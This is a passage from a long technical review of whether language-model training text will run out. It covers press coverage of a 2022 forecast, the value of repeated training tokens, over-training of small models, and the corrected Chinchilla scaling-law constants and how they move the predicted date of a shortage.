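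New Scientist covered the paper on 6 January 2023, and Kowatek's *AI chatbots could hit a ceiling after 2026* (2023) reproduces the opening of its article. The article said that high-quality text could run out within three years, "stalling AI progress". The paper had raised only the possibility of a slowdown, and had warned readers against concluding that one was inevitable.

The Batch, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gave an earlier date but treated it more cautiously. Its article *Will We Have Enough Data?* said a shortage of text could cause trouble "as early as this year", meaning 2023, the start of the paper's range. But it also explained how the authors had built both curves, warned that the margins of error were large, and listed better data efficiency and synthetic data among the developments that could make the forecast wrong. It reported that developers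 who accepted lower-quality text could postpone the shortage to between 2030 and 2040.

The paper gave several dates, so different outlets could take different years from it. Its abstract gives "before 2026" for high-quality text, its list of main findings gives 2023 to 2027, and its table has medians in 2024. People remembered the 2026 date. A year later, The Conversation's *Researchers warn we could run out of data to train AI* repeated the prediction, on the condition that current training trends continued. Fortune (2024) described the paper as forecasting a "2026 cutoff" for high-quality text.

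People were also still citing the 2024 date in April of that year. *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* (Quach, 2024) described headlines about a Stanford study according to which the largest models could run out of new text by December. But the study's leader did not expect companies to feel the shortage until at least the end of the decade.

Ausick and The Batch both left out the 20 per cent estimate, which was in Epoch AI's post but not in the paper. Their readers therefore had no easy way to learn that the forecasters thought a serious slowdown unlikely.

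## Repeated text and smaller models trained for longer, from late 2022

The 2022 arguments assumed, following the Chinchilla experiments, that a model trains on each piece of text only once and that developers choose the model size that gives the lowest loss for their training compute. Developers need less new text if they train on the same text several times, but more if they train a smaller model on more tokens, as many prefer to do.

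### From one pass to several

Most developers of large language models in 2022 made about one pass through their training data, as Google had with PaLM, and repeated only small, favoured sources such as Wikipedia. Research seemed to support this caution. In a 2022 experiment cited in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023), Hernandez and colleagues repeated just 0.1 per cent of the training data 100 times and got a significantly worse model. If repetition was that harmful, nostalgebraist's inventory of 3.2 trillion tokens was close to a hard limit on useful training.

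In November 2022 Meta AI released Galactica, a family of models for scientific work. The training corpus held only 106 billion tokens, 83 per cent of them from scientific papers. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) describes five models, from 125 million to 120 billion parameters, each trained on 450 billion tokens, or about 4.25 passes through the corpus. Loss on text kept out of training fell through four passes at every model size. Only the largest model began to overfit, at the start of the fifth pass, and the team stopped training there. That model's scores on 57 BIG-bench tasks, most of them unrelated to science, showed no sign of overfitting after four passes.

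The result surprised Taylor and colleagues, who suggested that careful selection of the text, or something about scientific writing, might explain it, but they tested neither idea. Galactica nevertheless led nostalgebraist to amend the essay on Chinchilla's implications. The experiment showed that training on the same text for a second, third and fourth pass was better than stopping after one, but Meta had no matching model trained on 450 billion fresh tokens with which to compare repeated and new text.

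### The discount for repeated tokens

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models to compare repeated text with fresh text. The models had 10 million to 9 billion parameters and trained on up to 900 billion tokens, for as many as 1,500 passes. In one set of runs, they fixed the model size and the total number of training tokens, and varied only how many of those tokens were distinct. Their largest model, with 8.7 billion parameters, trained on 178 billion tokens. Its final loss was only 0.5 per cent higher with four passes over 44 billion distinct tokens than with a single pass over fresh text.

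Test scores followed the same pattern. The team trained models of 2.8 billion parameters on 55 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 19 tasks, with random guessing set to zero. The average was 20.9 after one pass through the data and 20.6 after four, a difference within the noise. It fell to 19.7 after seven passes, 19.2 after fourteen and 14.1 after forty-four.

To predict such results, the team assumed that each repeat of a token is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. Adding up the passes gives a geometric series, which they approximated as

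D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as all the passes combined, and it replaces D in the Chinchilla formula. R* is a constant that sets how fast repeated text loses value. The team fitted it to 182 training runs and got 15.4, which makes each pass worth about 6 per cent less than the one before. For small R, D′ is almost equal to the total number of tokens processed. D′ never exceeds 16.4 times U, however large R becomes.

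A corpus of 3 trillion tokens, slightly less than nostalgebraist's inventory, gives the following values.

| Passes | Tokens processed | Equivalent fresh tokens | Value of the last pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 trillion | 3.0 trillion | 100% |
| 2 | 6 trillion | 5.9 trillion | 97% |
| 4 | 12 trillion | 11.2 trillion | 85% |
| 8 | 24 trillion | 19.9 trillion | 66% |
| 16 | 48 trillion | 31.7 trillion | 39% |
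| 40 | 120 trillion | 45.5 trillion | 8% |
| No limit | | 49.2 trillion | 0% |

Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that training on the same text up to about four times works almost as well as using fresh text, and that worthwhile gains continue until about sixteen passes, after which returns fade quickly. Four passes over 3 trillion tokens are therefore worth about 11 trillion tokens of fresh text. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 560 billion parameters instead of 150 billion. At the historical growth rate in Epoch AI's forecast, this factor of 3.7 would postpone a shortage by about two and a half years.

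The formula also discounts parameters, because a model much larger than its distinct text can support gains little from the extra ones. By the team's constants, the best model for one pass over 3 trillion tokens has about 153 billion parameters. Suppose a developer uses sixteen times the compute of that run to train a 600-billion-parameter model for four passes over the same tokens. With both discounts, the formula predicts 92 per cent of the reduction in loss that 12 trillion fresh tokens would give.

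The team also tried using code to make up for a shortage of English text. Up to half of the training tokens could be Python without lowering the average score on language tasks. They suggested doubling a corpus with code and then training on it for four passes, which would give eight times as many useful tokens. Adding code works best for small corpora. By nostalgebraist's estimate, GitHub holds too little code to double a corpus of 3 trillion tokens.

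The harm that Hernandez and colleagues found is compatible with these results, because they repeated a tiny part of the data many times, while Muennighoff and colleagues repeated the whole corpus evenly. Chai and Xiong (2026) compared such patterns directly in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*. They held the total and distinct token counts equal and found that loss rose when the repeats were concentrated on fewer passages, and also when one portion of the corpus was repeated several times before training moved on to the next.

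### When more passes make a model worse

Under the discount formula, repeated text can become worthless but never harmful. In the experiments, however, too many passes over the same text raised the loss. Muennighoff and colleagues removed most of the affected runs before fitting the formula, arguing that a developer can stop training before that happens. Later studies found that the harm depends on the size of the model.

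Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, kept the Chinchilla formula, counted repeated tokens as though they were fresh, and added a penalty:

P × R × N/U

P is a fitted constant, and the other letters mean the same as before. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and the number of parameters per distinct token. Even this simple version fitted the data better than the earlier formula, including the data Muennighoff and colleagues had published.

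The two formulas also lead to different recommendations for using extra compute. Muennighoff and colleagues favoured smaller models and more passes. They calculated, for instance, that Meta should have used the compute for its largest Galactica model to train a 40-billion-parameter model for almost 13 passes. Lovelace and colleagues instead recommended larger models and fewer passes once compute is plentiful. They compared the two formulas using 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. With the older formula, the best choice was 950 million parameters and seven passes, while with theirs it was 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model reached a perplexity of 17.73, against 19.34 for the smaller one. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. They based their formula on models with at most a billion parameters and 6 billion distinct tokens, far below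 the scale at which web text would run out.

Chai and Xiong measured the value of repeated tokens without relying on a fitted formula. They trained models of each size on increasing amounts of fresh text, then used these runs to find how much fresh text would have matched each run on repeated text. A second pass was worth 87 to 102 per cent of the same amount of fresh text. With up to 20 training tokens per parameter, the average value of the repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh tokens after four or five passes, compared with about 25 under the 2023 formula.

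Part of this large disagreement arises because the 2023 formula attributes some of the damage to surplus parameters rather than to the repeated text. If repetition accounts for the whole 0.5 per cent rise in loss in the 8.7-billion-parameter run, the team's fitted one-pass formula implies that repeated tokens were worth about 77 per cent as much as fresh ones. The discount formula alone gives 91 per cent. Chai and Xiong used much smaller models, mostly under 400 million parameters, and a different optimiser, so their lower value may not carry over. For the 3-trillion-token corpus, four passes are worth 7.5 trillion fresh tokens if repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones, and 9.9 trillion if they are worth 77 per cent as much. Across the three estimates, four passes multiply a corpus by between 2.5 and 3.7, and results from the larger runs support the upper part of that range.

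Chai and Xiong's experiments may also explain why only the largest of Meta's Galactica models overfitted. When they kept the corpus fixed, the best number of passes through it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion, but it hardly changed when the corpus grew with the model. Galactica's corpus had about 16 distinct tokens per parameter for the 6.7-billion-parameter model and less than one for the largest.

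### Spending compute to save text

The usual training methods date from a time when text was plentiful. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked what a developer could do with a fixed corpus and as much compute as necessary. They started with 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual settings, making more passes over the text or adding parameters lowered the loss at first and then raised it.

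Much stronger weight decay solved the problem. Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, which makes memorising passages harder. The best setting for the largest models was more than 30 times the usual one. With it, loss kept falling as the models grew, up to 140 times the size that the Chinchilla rule would recommend. The team then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. Five models of 1.4 billion parameters each together matched what the usual method would have achieved with 3.75 times as much text. The extrapolated factor for infinitely many, infinitely large models was 5.17.

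Those gains took a great deal of compute. By the 20-token rule, a corpus of 200 million tokens suits a model of 10 million parameters, but the five models had 7 billion parameters in total. In the same proportions, a corpus of 3 trillion tokens would need about 100 trillion parameters. A single well-regularised model, which gave a factor of 2.09, would still need 21 trillion. The team tested corpora of up to 1.6 billion tokens, about a two-thousandth of nostalgebraist's inventory, and relied on fitted curves to predict that the savings would persist at larger scale. The final model need not be as large as the ensemble. The team trained a single model of 300 million parameters partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model of its size.

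Milder use of the same idea also helps. Lovelace and colleagues raised weight decay to ten times its usual value and cut their overfitting constant, P, by about 70 per cent. The number of useful passes therefore depends partly on the training method, and the four-pass rule of thumb applies to methods developers had tuned for fresh text.

Another proposal replaces next-token prediction. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens. Each pass hides different tokens, so the same passage provides a new exercise. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that standard models perform better near the compute-optimal point, while diffusion models perform better when text is scarce and compute is abundant. But *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) traces most of the advantage to the random hiding of tokens. Standard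 models matched or beat diffusion models when trained with similar random noise and weight decay. A developer short of text may therefore get much of the benefit without switching to a diffusion model.

### Why developers train small models for longer

Running a finished model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it processes or produces. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added this cost to the Chinchilla calculation. For a model that will handle T tokens over its lifetime, the total compute is

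6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

They fixed a target loss and used DeepMind's formula to find the values of N and D that reach it with the least total compute. Reducing N makes both terms smaller, but the developer must then raise D to keep the same loss. When T is small compared with D, the answer is close to the Chinchilla rule. As T grows, the best model becomes smaller and its training longer. Training a model on more tokens than would be compute-optimal for its size is called over-training.

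One example starts from a compute-optimal model of 30 billion parameters that will process 10 trillion tokens after training. A model of 13.6 billion parameters can reach the same predicted loss with 2.84 times as much training text. Training it takes about 29 per cent more compute, but running it takes 55 per cent less, so total compute falls by 28 per cent. For a model of 7 billion parameters that will process only 100 billion tokens, the best choice is only slightly smaller, with 6 billion parameters and 1.18 times as much training text.

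These savings depend on small models continuing to improve long after the compute-optimal point. DeepMind had tested only up to about 100 tokens per parameter, and an earlier analysis had suggested that a model below some critical size could never catch up with a larger one. To test this, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, each for one pass over its data. Loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model, which had 150 million parameters, and at up to 1,000 for larger ones. But it fell more slowly than predicted by formulas fitted to ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters, so very long training saves less than DeepMind's formula suggests.

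The calculation also assumes that the developer can predict demand and has all the text the calculation requires. Sardana and colleagues describe their setting, with plenty of data and limited compute, as the opposite of the one Muennighoff and colleagues studied.

### From 20 tokens per parameter to thousands

Meta said it developed its LLaMA series, which began in 2023, partly because small models cost less to run. According to Sardana and colleagues, Meta trained the Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens and the Llama 3 models on 15 trillion. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) gives a figure of 6 trillion for Olmo 3 7B, a 2025 model. *Neurograf v1* (2026) documents a smaller and more recent example, a family of Romanian-first models. Its developers trained five sizes on the same 131 billion tokens, deliberately over-training the smaller ones.

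| Model | Year | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 2022 | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 2023 | 2 trillion | 290 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 2024 | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 2025 | 6 trillion | 860 |
| Neurograf v1, 160 million | 2026 | 131 billion | 791 |
| Neurograf v1, 6 billion | 2026 | 131 billion | 22 |

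Some small models are trained on far more tokens per parameter. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) lists SmolLM2-135M, which has 135 million parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, or nearly 15,000 per parameter. Such a ratio is weak evidence of pressure on the supply of text, because a very small model reaches it with a modest corpus. The two Neurograf models have ratios of 791 and 22 but used the same amount of text.

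A better measure is how much more text a developer uses than the Chinchilla rule recommends for the same training compute. Training Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual approximation. At 20 tokens per parameter, that compute would train a model of 77 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens. Meta used almost ten times as much text. DeepMind's formula predicts a loss about 0.02 lower for the larger model, but that model would take nearly ten times as much compute to run. At fixed training compute, the amount of text is proportional to the square root of the number of tokens per parameter.

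### How the two effects compare

Training on the same text four times multiplies the usable text by roughly 2.5 to 3.7. Over-training a model to Llama 2 7B's ratio of tokens to parameters multiplies the need for text by 3.8, so the two effects nearly cancel. At Llama 3 8B's ratio, the need grows almost tenfold, and four passes cover less than half of the increase. In the two examples from Sardana and colleagues, which hold model quality fixed instead of training compute, the need grows by a factor of only 1.2 to 2.8. Epoch AI accounted for both effects when it revised its forecast in 2024.

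Over-training also makes repetition more useful. Chai and Xiong found that at 300 training tokens per parameter, repeated tokens kept on average at least half the value of fresh ones for about ten passes, instead of four or five. At ten passes, a corpus would be worth about 5.5 times its size of fresh text. They did not test ratios as high as Llama 3 8B's.

How far to over-train depends on the developer's aims. A company that expects heavy use, or wants a model that runs on a phone, has good reason to use hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter. A laboratory that wants the best model it can train with its compute will stay much closer to 20. How much less useful repeated text is than new text depends more on the model's size and the training method than on the developer's aims. A developer who ran short of text could therefore stop over-training first and accept a larger model that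 costs more to run.

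## Corrections to the Chinchilla fit and their effect on the argument, from 2024

The July 2022 essay by nostalgebraist and the later calculations of how far to over-train small models both relied on DeepMind's parametric fit. In April 2024, Besiroglu and three colleagues at Epoch AI reported that the fit's published constants were wrong. They found that it contradicted DeepMind's other two methods and the ratio of tokens to parameters used to train Chinchilla. For Gopher's compute budget, the fit gave a best split of 40 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, or about 60 tokens per parameter, while DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter.

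### Recovering the data from a chart

To refit the formula, Besiroglu and colleagues needed the model size, compute and loss of each training run. They took these from a chart in DeepMind's paper, in which each run is a dot whose position gives the compute and model size and whose colour gives the loss. They converted the chart into a file that lists the exact position and colour of every dot, then used the axis labels and colour bar to convert these into compute, model size and loss. This gave them data for 245 of the more than 400 runs.

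The recovered losses are accurate only to about 0.01, because the colour bar has just 256 shades for losses between 2 and 5. These errors mostly average out over hundreds of runs. The model-size axis is a bigger worry because it has no tick marks, so the team had to assume that each label sat level with its value. If the labels were slightly off, every model would appear too large or too small by a similar factor. This would distort the estimated best ratio of tokens to parameters but hardly affect the exponents.

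The team left out five runs that had trained on less than 0.4 tokens per parameter and had losses up to 70 per cent higher than others with similar compute. It then fitted DeepMind's formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to the other 240 runs, using DeepMind's measure of error and range of starting values.

| Constant | Published | Before rounding | Corrected | Standard error of corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
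| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 1,293.23 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The model-size constants, A and α, hardly changed. The significant changes were in E, the loss that no amount of scaling can remove, and β, which sets how quickly extra text lowers the loss. With the corrected constants, doubling the tokens cuts the data term by 22 per cent instead of 18. B rose fivefold, but a larger B with a larger β gives similar losses over the range that DeepMind tested, which is also why the standard error of B is so large.

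### Two mistakes and an implausible interval

Rounding caused most of the visible misfit. Besiroglu and colleagues found the unrounded constants in comments in the source file of DeepMind's paper. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 matters because the formula raises the number of tokens to that power. For 100 billion tokens, the change inflates the data term by about 13 per cent. Restoring the missing digits closed almost nine-tenths of the gap in fit between the published constants and the corrected ones.

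The second mistake distorted the formula's recommendations more than the first. A fitting program adjusts the constants step by step and stops when further steps seem to reduce the error very little. DeepMind averaged the error over its training runs instead of adding it up. This made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the program stopped before it had found the best constants. As a result, even the unrounded values imply about three times as many tokens per parameter as the corrected ones at Gopher's compute budget.

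Early stopping also explains why DeepMind's error estimates were so narrow. The paper gave the exponent for model size an interval of 0.454 to 0.455. Researchers usually obtain such intervals by refitting the formula to many random resamples of the runs and measuring how much the result varies. When Besiroglu and colleagues did this, their 80 per cent interval was about 50 times as wide. The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so to get an interval as narrow as the one it published, DeepMind would have needed about 2,500 times as many runs as the team had recovered, or some 600,000. DeepMind's program stopped close to its starting values on every resample, so it produced nearly the same result each time.

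According to Besiroglu and colleagues, Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the Chinchilla paper, confirmed on Twitter that averaging had made the program stop early in both the main fit and the resampling.

For Gopher's compute budget, the corrected constants give an optimal model of 72 billion parameters trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, almost the same as Chinchilla. The correction also removes most of the disagreement between the parametric fit and Approach 1 about very large models. At 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the optimal amount of training data is about 45 trillion tokens under the published parametric fit, 21.2 trillion under Approach 1, and about 19 trillion under the corrected fit.

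### The July 2022 essay with the corrected constants

Besiroglu and colleagues listed nostalgebraist's essay among the works that had relied on the faulty constants, along with several by Epoch AI's own researchers, but did not redo its calculations. The figures in this part are new arithmetic, which follows the essay's steps with the corrected constants. For Chinchilla, the steps are:

- model-size term: 482.01 / (70 billion)^0.3478 = 482.01 / 5,915 = 0.081
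- data term: 2,085.43 / (1.4 trillion)^0.3658 = 2,085.43 / 27,737 = 0.075
- predicted loss: 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 = 1.974 (from unrounded terms)

The same steps for the other models give the following table, with the essay's original figures in brackets.

| Model | Model-size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.050 (0.052) | 0.132 (0.251) | 2.000 (1.993) |
| Chinchilla | 0.081 (0.083) | 0.075 (0.163) | 1.974 (1.937) |
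| PaLM | 0.040 (0.042) | 0.093 (0.192) | 1.950 (1.924) |
| Best split of PaLM's compute | 0.062 (0.087) | 0.059 (0.105) | 1.938 (1.882) |

With the corrected constants, the data terms are only about half as large as in the essay. Gopher still needed more text, since its data term is 2.6 times its model-size term, down from almost five times in the essay. The correction matters more for Chinchilla, whose data term was twice its model-size term in the essay, so that even the model DeepMind had built to correct the shortage of training text seemed to need far more of it. Its two terms are now nearly equal, as they should be when compute is well divided between model size and data and the exponents are similar.

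The essay claimed that no model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens, however large, could beat Chinchilla. The corrected fit contradicts this. The model-size term is zero for an infinitely large model, so its predicted loss on that text is 1.817 + 0.132 = 1.949, which is lower than Chinchilla's 1.974. A model with 2.2 trillion parameters would be large enough to beat Chinchilla. Even under the original fit, the claim held only because the constants were rounded. With DeepMind's unrounded constants, a model with more than 120 trillion parameters would have beaten Chinchilla.

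Such a model would still have been inefficient, because training 2.2 trillion parameters on 300 billion tokens takes almost seven times Chinchilla's compute to reach the same loss. The claim also remains true of every model that the essay compared. MT-NLG, the largest of those trained on no more text than Gopher, has a predicted loss of 1.995, so Chinchilla beats it with about a seventh of the parameters.

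PaLM matters most for the argument about supply. The best split follows from the solution given earlier for the parametric formula. PaLM's compute divided by six is 4.21 × 10²³, and the calculation then runs:

- G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β)) = (167.6 / 762.9)^(1/0.7136) = 0.120
- best model size: G × (4.21 × 10²³)^0.5126 = 154 billion parameters
- best amount of text: 4.21 × 10²³ / 154 billion = 2.7 trillion tokens

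The essay's figure was 6.7 trillion tokens, more than twice the 3.2 trillion in its inventory. The inventory is large enough to cover the corrected figure, as well as the 2.9 trillion tokens implied by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. If Google could have gathered everything in nostalgebraist's inventory, it would have had enough text to use PaLM's compute well.

Google's split of PaLM's compute between model size and training data also did less harm than people thought in 2022. Under the corrected formula, the best split would have lowered PaLM's predicted loss by 0.012, compared with 0.042 under the published one. Google could have reached PaLM's loss with 58 per cent of the compute, where the published formula implied little more than a quarter. Nardo estimated that Google wasted $9 million of the $12 million it spent on PaLM. On the same assumptions, the corrected figure is about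 $5 million.

The shortage remains, but it starts later and does less harm at first. The next table compares the two sets of constants when developers have only 3.2 trillion tokens and can use each once. "Compute wasted" is the share of the budget that a developer with unlimited text could save and still reach the same loss.

| Compute | Best amount of text, published | Best amount of text, corrected | Compute wasted, published | Compute wasted, corrected |
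|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM's | 6.7 trillion | 2.7 trillion | 15% | none |
| 10 times PaLM's | 24 trillion | 8.4 trillion | 68% | 28% |
| 100 times PaLM's | 84 trillion | 26 trillion | 93% | 76% |

The published formula implies that a training run with only about a tenth more compute than Chinchilla's would have needed the essay's whole inventory of text. The corrected formula raises that threshold to 1.4 times PaLM's compute, which is about five times as much. If compute doubled every six months, as Epoch AI assumed in 2022 for the near future, the correction would delay the shortage by a little over a year. The essay was wrong to say that the largest budgets of 2022 had already outgrown its inventory, although they were about to do so.

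### How firm are the corrected constants?

The corrected fit describes the same experiments better, but all of them were far smaller than the training runs that developers wanted to plan. Besiroglu and colleagues stressed this. At 10²⁶ FLOP, their 80 per cent range for the best ratio runs from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter, which corresponds to between 8 trillion and 26 trillion tokens of text.

The parameter counts in DeepMind's paper do not quite match those calculated from the models' dimensions, but the discrepancy turned out to matter little. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) repeated the corrected fit with three different sets of counts, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter each time. The ratio fell by 0.6 to 1.2 for each tenfold increase in compute, but the uncertainty was too large to establish a trend.

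The five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues left out matter more. When the team put them back, E rose to 1.89 and B rose to 12,530 (standard error 61,650). The team reported a best ratio of 25.6 tokens per parameter for this fit and called it consistent with the 20-token rule, but the fit's listed constants give only about 6 at Gopher's compute budget. Leaving the runs out is defensible, since they used fewer tokens per parameter than even MT-NLG, but the fit that includes them supports the rule less than the team suggested.

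Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found this problem in four sets of training runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data. They fitted the formula to each set in the standard way, then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. They compared the fits' predictions at 300 times the largest compute in each set. The predicted compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. For the Chinchilla runs, 300 times the largest budget is about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, not far above the compute used to train PaLM.

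Some of that ambiguity comes from poor fitting, and better methods can remove it. Mlodozeniec and Frei divided the possible constants into regions and calculated the smallest error that any constants in each region could achieve. They discarded every region that could not improve on the best fit so far and subdivided the rest, which guarantees a result close to the true optimum. The usual method had left errors between 2 and 180 per cent above the minimum. But good fitting is not always enough, because in an artificial example two sets of constants within 1 per cent of the minimum error gave compute requirements that differed 75-fold. All the comparisons on real runs held the ratio at 20 tokens per parameter, so they concern how fast loss falls as compute grows, not how to divide compute between parameters and tokens.

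DeepMind's second method, Approach 2, is biased because it fits a symmetrical parabola to a loss curve that usually rises faster on one side. The parabola's lowest point therefore lies slightly to one side of the true optimum.

Czech and colleagues measured the practical effect on the experiments that Meta had used to plan Llama 3. They recovered Meta's runs from a chart, as Besiroglu and colleagues had done with DeepMind's. At the budget of the largest Llama 3 model, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, fitting parabolas gave a token count about 60 per cent higher than fitting the formula directly. At fixed compute, more tokens mean a smaller model, so the ratio of tokens to parameters was about 2.6 times too high. The mistake would waste only 6.5 per cent of the compute, or roughly $1.4 million, because the loss curve is very flat near its lowest point. The two methods nearly agreed once the team removed budgets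 where the tested model sizes were not centred on the lowest point or the curve was too flat to locate it.

### Refits and a replacement formula

Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore of MIT proposed reducing the ambiguity by fixing some of the constants in advance. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, they argue from theory that both exponents are one third for all ordinary language models, and that only the coefficients depend on the text and the training method. With the exponents fixed at one third, they fitted the recovered Chinchilla runs and got a best ratio of 36.4 tokens per parameter, with a standard deviation of 2.1. At that ratio, a model trained with PaLM's compute would need 3.9 trillion tokens, again more than nostalgebraist's inventory.

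The small error margin is misleading, because the result depends heavily on how the formula represents model size. The figure of 36.4 comes from a formula with separate terms for width and depth, and applies to models with the ideal balance between the two. Liu and Gore also fitted a simpler formula, with a single term for size, to the same runs. Its coefficients imply about 24 tokens per parameter, or 3.2 trillion tokens for PaLM's compute. For Farseer, a separate collection of 404 training runs, they got 21.3 tokens per parameter. For Pythia, a public family of eight models, they got 60, with a standard deviation of 38. They suggested that Pythia's large batches might have raised its figure.

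Liu and Gore also question whether the data term measures a need for text. In their theory, the loss falls as training makes more and larger adjustments to the parameters, and the number of tokens predicts the loss only because most experiments use new text for every adjustment. Further passes over a large and varied enough collection might therefore work nearly as well as new text. They did not test this with repeated text. Experiments by others have shown that repeated text loses value, slowly over the first few passes and quickly after that, so the theory can be at most partly right that repeated text could replace new text.

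Researchers at Meta changed the formula itself. In DeepMind's version, the model-size term and the data term simply add up, which means that doubling a model lowers the loss by the same amount whether it trains on little text or a great deal. The Meta team tested this on the Farseer runs and found that larger models gained more from extra text than smaller ones did. Their formula, *Skaling*, adds one exponent to allow for this:

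L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1, the new formula is identical to DeepMind's, but the best fit to the Farseer runs has k near 0.4. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, DeepMind's formula puts the optimum at about 380 tokens per parameter, or 36 trillion tokens of text. The new formula and two estimates taken directly from the slope of the losses put it at 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, or 8 to 12 trillion tokens. All of these numbers are uncertain because the budget is about 5,000 times that of the largest run in the main Farseer collection. Still, Liu and Gore got 21 tokens per parameter from the same collection with an additive formula like DeepMind's, just by fixing the exponents.

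The new formula does not overturn the corrected Chinchilla fit, because the two formulas predicted losses about equally well on the recovered Chinchilla runs, where k was about 0.8. The Meta team suggests that differences in how developers tune their training runs may partly explain why only some collections of runs show a strong interaction between model size and amount of text.

### Better text and the best ratio

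The formula shows why better text could call for fewer tokens per parameter, as DeepSeek's researchers had found. Suppose a filter makes each token as useful as two ordinary ones. The data term then shrinks as if the developer had twice as much text, so the developer can get a better model by shifting some compute from training on more text to increasing model size. With both exponents at one third, the best ratio of tokens to parameters halves, for example from 20 to 10. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) also starts from the observation that a billion good tokens may be worth far more than a billion noisy ones, and adds a measure of quality to the Chinchilla formula.

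Experiments on modern web text do give low ratios. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on two large collections of filtered web pages, with no clear change as compute grew. But the ratio was about the same whichever method the researchers used to select text from those collections. If quality alone explained the low ratio, better selection should have lowered it further. Other differences from DeepMind's experiments, such as the training settings or the tokeniser, could be responsible. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* recommends stating the ratio in bytes per parameter, which would remove the tokeniser's effect.

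A lower ratio of tokens to parameters does not necessarily postpone a shortage of text, because filtering also reduces the supply. At fixed compute, the amount of text needed varies with the square root of the ratio, so halving the ratio cuts it by only 29 per cent. If the filter discards half the text to achieve this, developers run out of text at half the compute they could otherwise have used, although the filtering improves their models.

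### Growth, level and the date of a shortage

In all of this work, the best model size and amount of text still grow at nearly equal rates. In the corrected parametric fit, the best number of tokens grows as C^0.49, where C is compute. Liu and Gore got the same exponent from fixed-budget comparisons of the Chinchilla runs and 0.48 from Farseer. The Meta team's results differ most, with about 0.43 for Farseer and 0.54 for its own runs, but both are far above the 0.27 that OpenAI published in 2020. With 100 times as much compute, the best amount of text is therefore 7 to 12 times as large, compared with 3.5 times under the 2020 exponent.

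The level is much less certain. The following table shows how much text different ratios imply for PaLM's compute, calculated with the usual approximation.

| Estimate | Tokens per parameter | Tokens for PaLM's compute |
|---|---|---|
| *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, filtered web text | 10 to 12 | 2.1 to 2.2 trillion |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, corrected fit | 18 | 2.7 trillion |
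| DeepMind's rule of thumb | 20 | 2.9 trillion |
| *Neural Scaling Universality*, Farseer runs | 21 | 3.0 trillion |
| *Neural Scaling Universality*, Chinchilla runs, single size term | 24 | 3.2 trillion |
| *Neural Scaling Universality*, Chinchilla runs, ideal shape | 36 | 3.9 trillion |
| DeepMind's published parametric fit | 107 | 6.7 trillion |

Only the last row supports the essay's claim that the best use of PaLM's compute needed twice as much text as the inventory held. The inventory was large enough only if the true ratio is below 24, and the current evidence is not enough to tell whether it is.

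For a forecast, the useful quantity is the amount of compute at which developers run out. If r is the best number of tokens per parameter and S is the stock of text, the two meet when

C = 6 × S² / r

Doubling the ratio of tokens to parameters halves the compute at which training would use up the available text. If training compute doubles every six months, the shortage then comes six months earlier. An estimate of 36 tokens per parameter instead of 10 puts it about 11 months earlier. Besiroglu and colleagues gave a range of 4 to 40 for very large models, and the dates for the two ends of that range are about 20 months apart.

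Errors in the estimated stock of text matter more, because the formula squares the stock. At the same rate of compute growth, doubling the stock postpones the shortage by a year. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2022 that there were between 4.6 and 17 trillion words of high-quality text, and that range alone shifts the date by 23 months. All these intervals lengthen if compute grows more slowly. If compute doubled every 20 months, the uncertainty between 4 and 40 tokens per parameter would shift the date by five and a half years.

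## The revised forecast of 2024 and the claim of a data limit since

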